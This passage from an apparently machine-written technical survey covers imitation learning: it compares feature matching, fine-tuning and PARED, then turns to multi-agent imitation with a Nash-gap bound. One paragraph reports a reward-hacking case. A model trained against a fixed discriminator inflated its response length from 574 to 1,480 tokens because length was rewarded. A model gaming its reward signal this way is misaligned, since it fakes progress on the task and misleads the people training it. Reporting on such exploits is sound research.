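| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Feature matching did better than fine-tuning with few demonstrations and worse with many, although the 95% intervals for the smaller dataset overlap slightly. Combining the two gave the highest score in both cases. Closer matching may not explain the combination's success, because a measure of distance between the feature distributions increased in the reported runs that started PARED from the fine-tuned model. The distance fell by 69% when PARED started from the original model.

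A model can exploit a discriminator that stays fixed during training. Wiliński and colleagues' initial discriminator had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. When they kept it fixed while training the fine-tuned model, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the model won only 58.1% of comparisons. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average near 648 tokens.

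### Games with several learners

In the game described earlier, learned policies can match the experts' occupancies exactly and still be exploitable in states the experts never visited. Bergerault and colleagues study experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. They measure a learned policy by its Nash gap, the most any one player could gain by such a change. If the experts visit every state, matching their occupancies exactly makes the Nash gap zero.

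Approximate matching raises further difficulties even when the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the experts reach one state only after a long chain of steps, so a mistake there adds almost nothing to the discounted average error. Yet that mistake can change the other player's best action in every state. They also prove that, even when the game is fully known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given occupancy error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

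They obtain a usable bound when each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response to anything the others do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average L1 distance between a player's action probabilities and the corresponding expert's, over the states the experts visit. With $m$ players and rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap is at most

$$\frac{2m\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

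For two players and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the possible gain below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00025.
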